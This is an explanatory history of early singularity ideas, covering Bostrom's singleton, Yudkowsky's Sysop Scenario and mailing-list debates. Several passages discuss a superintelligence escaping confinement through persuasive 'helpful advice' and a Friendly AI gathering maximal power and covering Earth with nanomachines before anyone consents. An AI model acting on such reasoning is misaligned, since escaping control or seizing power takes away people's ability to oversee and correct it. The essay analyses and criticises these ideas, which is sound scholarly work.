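# The singleton and the Sysop: early visions of the world after the singularity, and their rivals

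## Who were the early singularity thinkers, and what did they expect?

The singleton and the Sysop Scenario are two ideas about who would hold power in a world with minds far more capable than human ones. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The Sysop Scenario is a version in which a benevolent superintelligence runs the physical world roughly as an operating system runs a computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, developed it around 2000. People argued over both ideas between about 1998 and 2005, mostly on internet mailing lists. Most participants expected machines to overtake human intelligence within their own lifetimes.

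### Vinge's singularity

The name for that event came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge first tried to put the idea in print in a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The mailing lists argued over a later version, the March 1993 talk *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In it, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

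Superhuman intelligence might arise in four ways. Researchers might build a computer that was awake and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely joined to their machines that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge expected a break with the past because machines could greatly speed up trial and error. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run experiments in their heads, thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of us as we are of the animals, and it could work on designing its successor. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in conversation in the 1950s,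 but for accelerating technology in general. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea. In his sense, the singularity is the point at which such intelligence comes into existence and begins to shape events.

This drew on an older argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it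 under control.

The first step of this argument is sound, since a machine that beats every human designer can improve on what humans designed. But it doesn't follow that each improvement will be as easy as the one before, and much of the later disagreement about the speed of self-improvement was over whether it would be.

Vinge agreed with Good that machine intelligence would run away, but he was less comfortable with the result. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that no one could stop the runaway, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

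Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology, had suggested that people could safely examine and use a superhuman machine's results if it were physically confined or had built-in rules. Vinge doubted that confinement would work. He compared the machine to a person under house arrest whose masters think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous model. Both arguments are intuitions, and Vinge offered no proof of either. The second also assumes that there are competitors, which a singleton would eliminate.

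The prisoner who merely thinks fast was an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity. A strongly superhuman mind would be a different kind of mind. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years without gaining any human insight.

People could still set the initial conditions, as a small push sets off an avalanche, though Vinge admitted that they might not know which push was right. He also acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. Some researchers thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could leave those machines short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would level off before any system woke up.

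### Three technologies

Nearly everyone on the lists took three technologies for granted: self-improving AI, molecular nanotechnology and uploading.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time, until it passes human ability. He thought the closest existing program was Eurisko, by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, which had come up with new ideas in game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. At first he thought a whole open-source industry, modeled on Linux, would have to build it. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he marked much of the plan as obsolete because he now thought a private research team might be able to build it alone.

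A "hard takeoff" is a rise from roughly human to superhuman ability that is too fast for society to respond to. Vinge had already wondered what the world might look like a day or two after the event. Yudkowsky gave the simplest model of it in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay whose first version he wrote at seventeen. Suppose that computer speeds double every two years while humans do the research, and that computers with human ability then take over the research. Their first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in this model computing speed becomes infinite four years after the computers take over.

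Robin Hanson, an economist, criticized this model on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998. He argued that if the doubling time depended so directly on the amount of thought that goes into hardware, decades of hiring more engineers should have shortened it, but they hadn't. He added that nobody would expect doubling the number of researchers next year to halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a plausible forecast. He said the real force would come from minds that improved the quality of their thinking as well as its speed. He had replaced the arithmetic with a claim that neither side could test in 1998. Vinge also joined the discussion and rated a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of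 very large software.

Molecular nanotechnology meant machines that build objects atom by atom, as Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). People on the lists thought it might allow a superintelligence that existed only as software to start rebuilding the physical world soon afterwards. It was also what they feared most, because machines that can build anything can build copies of themselves. "Grey goo" was the standard name for copying that never stops. Yudkowsky considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he based his target dates on that threat. He guessed that 2010 was the deadline for reaching the singularity before a nanotechnological war. People other than enthusiasts were worried too. In March 2000 a subscriber posted to one of the lists a *Washington Post* article by Joel Garreau (2000) on the warnings of Bill Joy, the chief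 scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that self-replicating technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, will not be hard to build, so the danger would come from "rogue individuals" rather than rogue states.

Uploading means copying a human mind from a brain and running it on a computer. It was a route to the singularity, since an upload on fast hardware would have at least Vinge's weak superhumanity. Many on the lists also hoped it would let them avoid death. Uploading would change what government means, because whoever runs the computer controls the laws of nature for the people who live on it as software. Comparing a government to an operating system was therefore more literal than it sounds.

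In the early plan, a seed AI would improve itself to the level where it could "decide what to do next". Its decisions would depend heavily on what it wanted, which the plan covers only briefly. Some time between 2000 and 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His answer was "Friendly AI", an AI that wants to benefit people and keeps wanting to as it changes itself. Keeping that desire is the harder part, because a seed AI rewrites its own code and its good intentions may not survive the changes.

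### The lists and the people

The Extropians e-mail list was the oldest of the meeting places. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, started the magazine *Extropy* with T. O. Morrow in 1988. Ben Goertzel recalls in *The Extropian Creed* that the first issue had a print run of 50 copies. The Lifeboat Foundation dates the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1990, and More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, dates the e-mail list to 1991. Its subscribers were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain.

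By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted something more practical. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) he repeated the usual complaints that the Extropians seldom discussed what to do now and had no resources to do it with. He announced a new list with restricted entry, though he said he would relax the standards for any interested millionaire. He posted the announcement on 5 April and set the launch for Sunday 11 April. The list's charter gives the date as Sunday 11 March, and later chronologies have copied the month, but 11 March was not a Sunday that year. The charter also ruled out discussion of whether a future is desirable in principle, which had to go back to the Extropians.

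They soon had another mailing list, SL4, which carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. The transadmin list was running by September of that year. In one exchange there, a member, Alex Future Bokov, asked whether an "Earthweb", a worldwide network of people and markets taken from a Marc Stiegler novel, might guard the world against nanotechnological disaster as effectively as an AI could. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, answered that good ideas were not the bottleneck. He argued that somebody had to enforce them, and that a superintelligence could build the necessary technology quickly and use it "according to a unified set of motives".

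Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 27 July 2000. Its stated mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. Brian Atkins argued for its views on the lists, and Michael Anissimov became its advocacy director in 2004.

Most of the others had no stake in the institute. Bostrom was finishing a doctorate in London when the arguments began. Anders Sandberg was a Swedish neuroscientist who worked with computer models of the brain, and Eugen Leitl was a chemist in Germany. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, had written a popular book on the singularity, *The Spike* (1997). Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital cash, posted to the Extropians from 1997 to 2003 and to SL4 from 2002 to 2008, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai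 publications*. Gordon Worley, an SL4 regular, wanted a mindless controller instead of the Sysop.

### Libertarians and Powers

Extropians were likely to oppose any proposal for a supreme power. More's list of the dogmas they challenge put "centralized, coercive governance" directly after the inevitability of death. The magazine covered how to abolish income tax, how currencies might compete, and how free markets and voluntary associations could take over the useful functions of government. *The Politics of Transhumanism* names "spontaneous order", order that arises from many people's separate choices without a planner, as one of the movement's founding goals.

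Yudkowsky, who proposed the Sysop Scenario, shared much of his critics' distrust of government. He described the ethics of the Extropians list as "anarchocapitalistic", meaning that private firms and contracts should replace the state entirely, and at the turn of 2000 his e-mail signature, as in *This magic millennium*, still included the words "Voting for Libertarians". He had to explain why a superintelligence in charge of everything would not be the worst government of all.

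Both sides borrowed their vocabulary from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All Over Again* (2017) explains that Vinge's forecasts had made the far future impossible to write about. He solved this by dividing the galaxy into "Zones of Thought". In the inner zones the laws of nature limit intelligence, which leaves room for stories on a human scale. Godlike beings called the Powers live beyond the outermost border. *Book review from my archives* compares our understanding of them to a goldfish's understanding of us. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, an expedition wakes a Power called the Blight after five billion years of sleep, and it starts to absorb civilizations by the million.

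On the mailing lists, a "Power" therefore meant any superintelligence, and a "Blight" was one that consumes everything within its reach. Sceptics used "Blight" as shorthand for what they feared from a single supreme mind, while supporters of such a mind used it for what might emerge if a friendly superintelligence did not come first.

### The main texts, 1993–2005

The dates of Yudkowsky's writings follow Timelines.

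- **March 1993:** Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*.
- **November 1996:** Yudkowsky, *Staring into the Singularity*, first version.
- **1998:** Yudkowsky, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, first version. In the same year More issued version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, the movement's creed.
- **January 2000:** Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity*, version 1.0, after a draft in 1999.
- **May 2000:** Yudkowsky, *Coding a Transhuman AI* 2.0a, the design for a seed AI that made most of the plan obsolete.
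- **June 2001:** Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, version 1.0.
- **May 2004:** Yudkowsky, *Collective Volition*, later *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.
- **2005:** Bostrom, *What Is a Singleton?*

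## What counts as a singleton?

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one agency at the top. He borrows the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He writes that the agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

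### The two powers

To count as a singleton, an agency needs both security against attack and control over how others live. A hermit in an impregnable fortress would be secure but have no influence on anyone else's life. A government that taxed everyone on Earth would have control, but it wouldn't be a singleton if a coup could topple it.

A world government would also fall short if self-governing colonies in space, or aliens, were close enough to affect the Earth. Even if the colonists were peaceful, the government couldn't prevent every threat to its supremacy if they could build their own weapons and it had no way to stop them, however complete its control on the ground. Bostrom accepts that the universe could hold many singletons, provided that they are too far apart for any causal contact. A government could therefore stop being a singleton without changing at all, if a distant neighbour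 built faster ships.

Taken literally, "any threats" may include some that no agency could prevent. The Technically Exists blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) introduces the inevitable threat, which eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, although the agency may be able to delay it. If every possible agency faces such a threat, there can be no singletons. The difficulty disappears if only rivals count as threats, which is probably what Bostrom meant. When he describes the superintelligent machine that would qualify, he requires only that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans.

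### From a world republic to a moral code

A world dictatorship could have both powers, and so could a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine or a "transcending upload", Bostrom's term for an uploaded human mind enhanced to superintelligence. In all these cases it is easy to say who holds the power. A singleton doesn't need anyone to rule over, though. According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry on a discussion site where people later took up many of the same ideas, a singleton doesn't have to support a civilization and might wipe one out on coming to power.

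In Bostrom's other two examples, nobody is in charge. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. He counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) had already proposed a "strong convergence hypothesis", that all sufficiently advanced cultures become alike. He offered it as one possible reason why nobody has seen aliens colonizing the galaxy. If there were a sound reason not to colonize everything within reach, every superintelligence might find it. Those superintelligences might then run their civilizations, or explain the reason so clearly that any government would accept it.

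That argument only requires the civilizations to behave alike. A singleton requires more, because people can hold the same value and still fight. If everyone came to believe that their own family should own as much land as possible, they would share a value but fight over land. Convergence creates a single agency only if the shared values concern the world as a whole, so that nobody minds who carries them out.

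The last example is a self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom imagines one whose followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted it, and can monitor and enforce compliance, it may be in everyone else's interest to join. As a simple model, suppose that a person gains 1 unit from dealing with the whole population, that following the code lowers a person's total by *c*, and that a fraction *p* of people already follow it and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. A follower can deal only with other followers and ends up with *p* − *c*, while an outsider can deal only with other outsiders and ends up with 1 − *p*. A person therefore does better by joining once *p* is greater than (1 + *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.2, for example, the code will spread by itself once more than 60% of people follow it.

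For Bostrom, a universally adopted moral code counts as a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society. Everyone might obey a code that forbade theft, for example, and still be unable to do anything together. Few moral codes of the past would have met this condition, even if the whole world had adopted them.

According to Bostrom, a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it did. He warns against picturing it as a single huge bureaucracy. If it were a superintelligent machine, its inhabitants might hardly notice it in daily life. It could enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and it might even encourage diversity if that served its goals.

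Bostrom had given a more concrete version on the Extropians list on 29 November 1998. If people lived as uploads, he wrote, the singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure one another, steal, or use force to keep others from joining communities of their choice. He was replying to another subscriber, Peter McCluskey, who thought "noncoercive world government" was the right name for such an arrangement. McCluskey added that the phrase sounded odd, probably because it would be hard to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires at once. Bostrom answered that being free of coercion doesn't mean having all your desires satisfied. Bostrom's example of the uploads is close to the Sysop of about two years later.

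### The history of the word

In a footnote, Bostrom describes his 2005 paper as a write-up of informal remarks he published in 2002. But he was already using the word "singleton" on the Extropians list by 8 September 1998, and Yudkowsky wrote of a "singleton substrate" in December 2001.

The list was discussing Vinge at the time. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) had announced two weeks of open debate for September, after 34 people were invited to comment on Vinge's writings and 13 had replied. Yudkowsky had attributed to Bostrom the idea of a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom presumed that this meant his "singleton thesis" and objected that the description could mislead, since a singleton could choose to have a fiercely competitive ecology inside itself. He repeated his earlier definition of a singleton as a power without external competition, whose behaviour is "constrained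 only by physical nature and by self-imposed standards". His thesis was that a permanent singleton would form in the fairly near future. He also linked to a "bulky but very unfinished" paper on the subject, so the term must be at least slightly older than this exchange.

The idea goes back to August 1997 or earlier. In an argument about defences against self-replicating machines, Bostrom said he found it very dubious to assume that the first power with nanotechnology would not obtain "world dominion". Mark Grant disagreed, and replied by rewriting Bostrom's sentence as if from 1937, about the first nuclear power, and as if from 1337, about the first power with gunpowder. He also accused Bostrom of siding with the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs everyone it meets. Bostrom answered that he was not taking sides, only discussing what was likely to happen.

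The definition changed between 1998 and 2005. The early version requires only the absence of rivals, so a solitary being in an otherwise empty universe would satisfy it. The later version adds control over a domain and security against internal threats. It also omits the phrase about physical nature, which would have dealt with the problem of inevitable threats, since a power subject to the laws of physics can still be free of competitors.

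Many subscribers took the word to mean one gigantic mind. In November 1998 one of them, Christophe Delriviere, suggested that a singleton with nowhere left to expand would probably go a little insane. Sandberg replied that it would probably cope well with its own environment, and would likely be mentally flexible enough to recover from bad states if it consisted of diverse, loosely bound subintelligences. He also called the whole hypothesis debatable and saw no reason to prefer it to a "multitude hypothesis", in which the number of diverging entities grows exponentially.

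Yudkowsky (1998) objected to the question of whether the singularity would produce one entity or many. He asked whether being one entity meant having one set of memories, one set of goals, one consciousness, or something else, and argued that people couldn't answer the question until they had decided what separated "many" from "one". Later the same day he doubted that there was a valid distinction at all, since the parts of a brain have inputs and outputs just as individuals do. He questioned the need for five billion copies of the algorithm for walking, and guessed that separate individuals would exist only if moral concerns outweighed efficiency, or if limits such as the speed of light made full integration impossible.

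Sandberg objected to relying on a central server because a communications fault there could leave everyone temporarily handicapped. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SI*, replied that five copies of an algorithm might give as much protection as five billion. They were arguing about software design, and neither answer would have shown whether one agency or several ruled the world.

Bostrom joined the discussion on 22 November and admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He wrote that a singleton did not imply "a unity of mind" and could contain many independent minds, including human ones. The concept had more to do with global efficiency. This let him avoid counting minds, but he still had to explain when a collection of minds acts as one.

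### Wei Dai's four categories

On 15 May 2002 Wei Dai suggested that the situation after the singularity would probably fall into one of four categories, which he distinguished by counting minds. He had not seen convincing arguments that any of them was more likely than the rest. The right-hand column shows how Bostrom's definition applies to each.

| Dai's category | What it contains | Is it a singleton for Bostrom? |
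|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One superintelligence, which does not reproduce because it can't be sure of its offspring | Yes, if it is secure and in control |
| Happy family | Several superintelligences, all perfectly friendly with one another | Usually, if they can act together |
| Violent competition | Superintelligences that fight over resources and may reproduce | No |
| Non-violent competition | The same rivals, but violence doesn't pay, for instance because defence is much easier than attack | Only if a shared, enforced code keeps the peace and coordinates them |

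Dai's categories apply only to the "top-level" physical world. If a Sysop ran a simulation whose inhabitants fought one another, the category of the world outside would not change. Bostrom had similarly allowed that a singleton could contain a tooth-and-claw ecology.

The two schemes differ in how they classify a group of superintelligences with identical goals. There might be a thousand of them, each at a different star, all descended from the same original. Each wants every thinking being to live free of coercion, and none cares which of them brings this about. They have no leader. When a hostile power appears near one star, the nearest members respond and the others send help, because each would have done the same in their place. They divide up matter and territory by the same principles everywhere. Dai classifies them as a happy family because there are a thousand of them. Bostrom's definition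 makes them a singleton if no rival can defeat them together, since they then have both of the powers he requires.

Dai's lone superintelligence has no offspring because it can't guarantee how they would turn out, a problem the family in this example has solved. Dai's distinction therefore depends on whether a mind can make other minds that it can trust, while Bostrom's depends on whether a world can act as one. Someone designing a superintelligence would care a great deal about Dai's distinction, but the people living under it might never notice which kind of world they were in.

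Friendliness doesn't guarantee coordination either. If messages take decades to travel between the stars, two members of the family might respond to the same danger in ways that work against each other, even though both want the same result. If this happened often enough, the family would no longer be a singleton, even if its members stayed friendly.

Even Dai couldn't always tell his first two categories apart. Eugen Leitl had argued that singletons either fail completely or explode into a Blight, the destructive Power in Vinge's novel. Dai replied that the Blight was itself either a singleton or a happy family.

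### Does the concept predict anything?

The concept of a singleton is broad enough to cover a parliament, a tyrant, a machine and a moral consensus, but Bostrom said in November 1998 that it excluded waste on a global scale. Hanson had described a race to colonize space in which competitors burn up resources that everyone could have used, and Bostrom said that such a race was incompatible with a singleton. He admitted that the hypothesis did not specify which goals a singleton would pursue efficiently, and that many were possible.

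This answer is weaker than it looks, because waste can only be judged against a goal, and almost any outcome is efficient for someone who wants exactly that. A singleton that valued competition for its own sake might stage a race very like Hanson's, and an observer who saw only the ships could not tell it from a real one.

Bostrom's 2005 paper gives a better answer, which is that all singletons share the *ability* to solve global coordination problems. Whether a world has this ability depends on what would happen if circumstances changed. Suppose everyone in Hanson's race came to regret it. Without a singleton, the race might continue anyway, because whoever stopped first would lose out to the others. A singleton that wanted to end the race could do so. Knowing that a world has a singleton therefore helps us predict which changes are possible there, but not what daily life would be like or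 whether the singleton would be good or bad.

A later explanation on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, blurs this point. There, humanity would constitute a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent, so the test is behaviour rather than ability. People living under Bostrom's nearly invisible enforcer could spend centuries pursuing unrelated projects. Humanity would not look like a coherent agent during that time, even though the enforcer would still have both powers.

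Sandberg's multitude hypothesis has the opposite problem, since it excludes less than he seems to have intended. An exponentially growing crowd of diverging entities could exist within a singleton, as long as something prevented any of them from challenging it. The two hypotheses conflict only if the crowd has no common authority.

The term is so broad that a forecast of a singleton could come true in very different ways. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and a world republic, rule by a machine or a worldwide moral code would each prove him right. But evidence for one of these is hardly evidence for the others. A long historical trend towards larger states, for instance, doesn't show that the first superintelligence will take over the world, so anyone defending the Sysop Scenario needs arguments about machines in particular.

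Yudkowsky ended his 1998 objection with a "bonus question", asking why anyone cared whether the singularity would be one or many. Bostrom replied that several futures might be possible, and that human choices before the singularity might decide between them. He wanted to know what the possibilities were so that people could try to bring about the one they liked best.

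## What would a Sysop do?

The Sysop most closely resembles one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton, the superintelligent machine. The name is short for "system operator", the person who ran a shared computer or bulletin board and decided what its users could do. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Sysop as a superintelligent AI that provides an "operating system" for all the matter in the Solar System. He also called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, including making them superintelligent, unless the request broke the rules of citizenship. For example, it would refuse to kill someone, to upload a person against their will, or to let you use more than your share of the Solar System's resources.

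### The first Sysop, March 2000

Yudkowsky was using the word "Sysop" by 12 March 2000, in an argument on the Extropians list with a subscriber named D. den Otter. Den Otter distrusted AI and wanted a group of people to upload themselves at the same moment instead. The plan was to test the process on rodents, dogs and monkeys, have an ordinary computer run it, and perhaps shoot the uploads into space in separate capsules. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed a "Sysop Mind" that would offer den Otter the chance to upload and upgrade, then keep the resulting "OtterMind" from harming anyone.

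To do that, the Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than the OtterMind and have either far stronger physical defences or control over the OtterMind's access to the outside world. Yudkowsky thought control over access was more likely. The OtterMind would act only through a "Sysop API" (application programming interface), a set of requests it could make of the Sysop. He doubted this would feel constricting, since the OtterMind could reach any goal that didn't conflict with the Sysop's own as easily as if it were the Sysop.

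Den Otter hoped for an exception for self-defence, because otherwise the OtterMind would be defenceless. Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop would defend it. He argued that a thousand uploads who couldn't trust one another would need a peace treaty, and that a Sysop could keep them from harming each other and divide the resources equally. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but thought it safer not to, because planning for one would cause so much public anxiety. Later that night he suggested that the Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, which he still considered much better than the alternatives.

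By September 2000 people on the list were using the phrase "Sysop Scenario", and Eugen Leitl was complaining about the constant descriptions of how wonderful the Sysop would be. A physical environment that a superintelligence runs in this way is called an "intelligent substrate", though it is unclear who first used that phrase. Alex Future Bokov used the word "MatterOS" for something similar, also in September 2000.

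### The Transition Guide

The version in *Creating Friendly AI* starts with a different machine, the "Transition Guide", a Friendly AI at or well above the transhuman level. Its job is to get humanity safely to whatever comes after the singularity, and its influence on the world could differ in kind from that of any group of humans. Yudkowsky's earlier plan had similarly aimed for a mind beyond the human level, powerful enough to avert disaster and lead the way onward.

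The Guide would first have to decide whether to take that power. Some people thought no truly Friendly AI would, even temporarily. Yudkowsky answered that they were confusing absolute physical power with the absolute social power of a dictator. An entity that could do anything might choose to do nothing, and we would never notice it. Humans fear concentrated power because evolution gave them a tendency to abuse it, and he saw no reason to expect that tendency in a mind that evolution hadn't shaped. He therefore thought that the Guide should race to superintelligence and gain as much material power as it could. But this conclusion depended on the claim that only humans can be corrupted by power, and he wanted the AI to be able to judge that claim for itself.

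The argument addresses only one way a machine could come to abuse power. Yudkowsky's own Guide has no evolved lust for power, yet it gathers as much as it can because power is useful for doing good. A machine with slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to gather power, and could do harm with it without becoming corrupt.

If the Guide did choose to go ahead, and the takeoff was hard, Yudkowsky expected four steps:

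1. The Guide develops nanotechnology by whatever route takes the least physical time.
2. It builds a Sysop, or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with "nanobots, femtobots, Planckbots", or whatever the smallest possible machines turn out to be.
4. It offers every living person a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying behind on Earth. People could also stay for a while to think about it.

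Yudkowsky had a shortcut in mind for the first step. Commercial laboratories already made custom DNA to order, and others made proteins from DNA. An AI that could work out how proteins fold could design molecular machines, order the parts, and have nanotechnology as soon as they were delivered. This was too optimistic about what folding alone would make possible. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and nanotechnology of Drexler's kind did not follow, though a superintelligence might still find the remaining steps easy.

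The fourth step was partly an answer to the worry that only the rich would benefit from the singularity. Yudkowsky thought this could happen only if the change were slow and no Friendly AI were in charge of it, because a superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own".

People get a choice only at the fourth step, after the Sysop's machines have spread over the planet. They can refuse to be uploaded, but nobody has asked them whether they want a Sysop. Samantha Atkins, a subscriber to the Extropians list, had seen this problem in September 2000 and was not sure how the Sysop would establish its peace "without doing violence to at least parts of humanity".

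### Matter as protected memory

An operating system gives each program its own region of memory and stops any program that tries to write into another's. In the Sysop Scenario, each person's living space would be a similar "memory partition", and nobody could kill, harm or alter the person living there without explicit permission. Yudkowsky compared this rule to the conservation of momentum, which people obey because they cannot break it, not out of respect. People would have "total local freedom" inside their own partitions.

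If someone hated the idea of interference, the Sysop could make itself invisible to them and let them do anything they liked with the matter they controlled. But if they tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error, a message that Windows users of the time knew well from crashing programs. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he only wanted to show that an omnipotent machine doesn't have to meddle.

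The Sysop has to understand more than an ordinary operating system does. An operating system can check whether a program may write to an address without knowing what the program is for. But a laser that can burn through a wall might be a weapon or a tool for cutting rock, so the Sysop has to work out what the laser's owner is about to do. It also has to judge what counts as permission, for instance when someone agrees to something after hearing a lie. Yudkowsky told Bokov that the controller he had in mind was "not literally an OS" and needed superintelligence.

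Protected memory would also not stop a person from creating a conscious being inside their own partition and torturing it, one of the crimes Yudkowsky most wanted to prevent. He wrote that the underlying system would step in, so freedom within a partition would not be quite total. To do this, the Sysop would have to know what was happening inside every partition, and nobody would have any privacy from it.

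Communities could still have their own rules. They might run virtual operating systems, which Yudkowsky called "Sysop skins", on top of the real one. One community might share all its property, for example, while its neighbour charged for everything. But no skin could give its members permission to abuse someone, just as a virtual machine can't give its programs more access than the host allows. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look like this, because it didn't seem strange enough to be real.

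Yudkowsky took the picture of separate communities from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in "polises", each with its own operating system. A new mind in a polis becomes a citizen once it is self-aware, and from then on nobody can intervene in it without its consent. A citizen who goes insane may therefore spend tens of thousands of years in confusion and pain, too damaged to authorize help. Yudkowsky wrote that this passage had affected his entire train of thought about the singularity, but he reprinted it with bracketed questions, asking whether the citizen hadn't seen the insanity coming and why they hadn't authorized help in advance.

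His working assumption was "volition-based Friendliness", which lets each individual decide what is good, as far as possible. The AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do something about them where it finds them. It should also try to fulfil people's requests. Under this assumption, death is wrong only when the person who dies didn't want to die. Egan's citizen is a hard case because when someone can no longer form a wish, the Sysop can respect only their earlier wishes.

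Leitl asked how a Sysop could calculate every path that society might take and pick the best of all possible worlds. Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed this. He wanted a Sysop that was friendly and preserved individual rights, which requires far less prediction. Leitl also asked how one mind could settle events light-years apart, and what would happen if its parts disagreed. Yudkowsky thought the parts were no more likely to have conflicting motives than to disagree about the laws of arithmetic.

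That reply covers values but not information. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so two parts of a Sysop that far apart could each let a different person claim the same asteroid before either part heard from the other. They could undo the mistake later, or avoid it by making people wait. Neither solution would do much harm in a dispute over an asteroid, but a Sysop that has to block an attack can't wait four hours for advice, so each part would need enough intelligence and authority to act alone.

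### The people who stay

Atkins had also complained that the scenario assumed everyone would want to live on a chip. Some people would want physical bodies, and some would never want to live in virtual reality. *Creating Friendly AI* suggested that the Earth might become a refuge for them, although Yudkowsky expected this only if people wanted it. He borrowed the word "pedestrian" for someone who chooses to keep a human mind and twentieth-century technology despite having other choices. In his comparison, pedestrians are slow and get wet in the rain, but they have rights and "you can't just run them over".

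People who stayed on Earth could avoid uploading, but the Sysop would keep watch there too, as unobtrusively as possible. It would stop anyone who tried to absorb the other refugees, start a community for torturing people, or use a home computer to create an AI that could suffer.

Yudkowsky thought it would be fair to leave the whole planet to the people who stayed on Earth if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. He gave no figures, but the Earth has about 1/450 of the mass of the planets, and 1/450 of six billion people is about 13 million. If the Sun counts as well, the Earth's share falls to about three millionths, and 18,000 people would be enough. But if a billion people stayed, a sixth of humanity would be living on 1/450 of the planetary matter, and fairness would seem to require that they keep a claim to some of the rest.

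### A six-billionth of the Solar System

The planets have a combined mass of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg. Divided equally among six billion people, this would give each person about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ kg, the mass of a ball of rock more than 60 kilometres across. Most of each share would be hydrogen and helium, since Jupiter and Saturn make up over nine tenths of the total, but nobody would expect to use up that much material.

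But uploads can copy themselves. If a person makes a copy and splits the share equally with it, and every copy keeps doing the same, each has 4.5 × 10¹⁷ / 2ⁿ kg after *n* doublings. After ten doublings there are about a thousand copies, each with more than 4 × 10¹⁴ kg. After 30 there are about a billion, each with about 400,000 tonnes. After 59 doublings, which take less than a minute if each takes a second, each copy has less than a kilogram.

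A larger inheritance would hardly help. The Sun has about 740 times the mass of all the planets combined, but including it would delay the same result by only about ten doublings.

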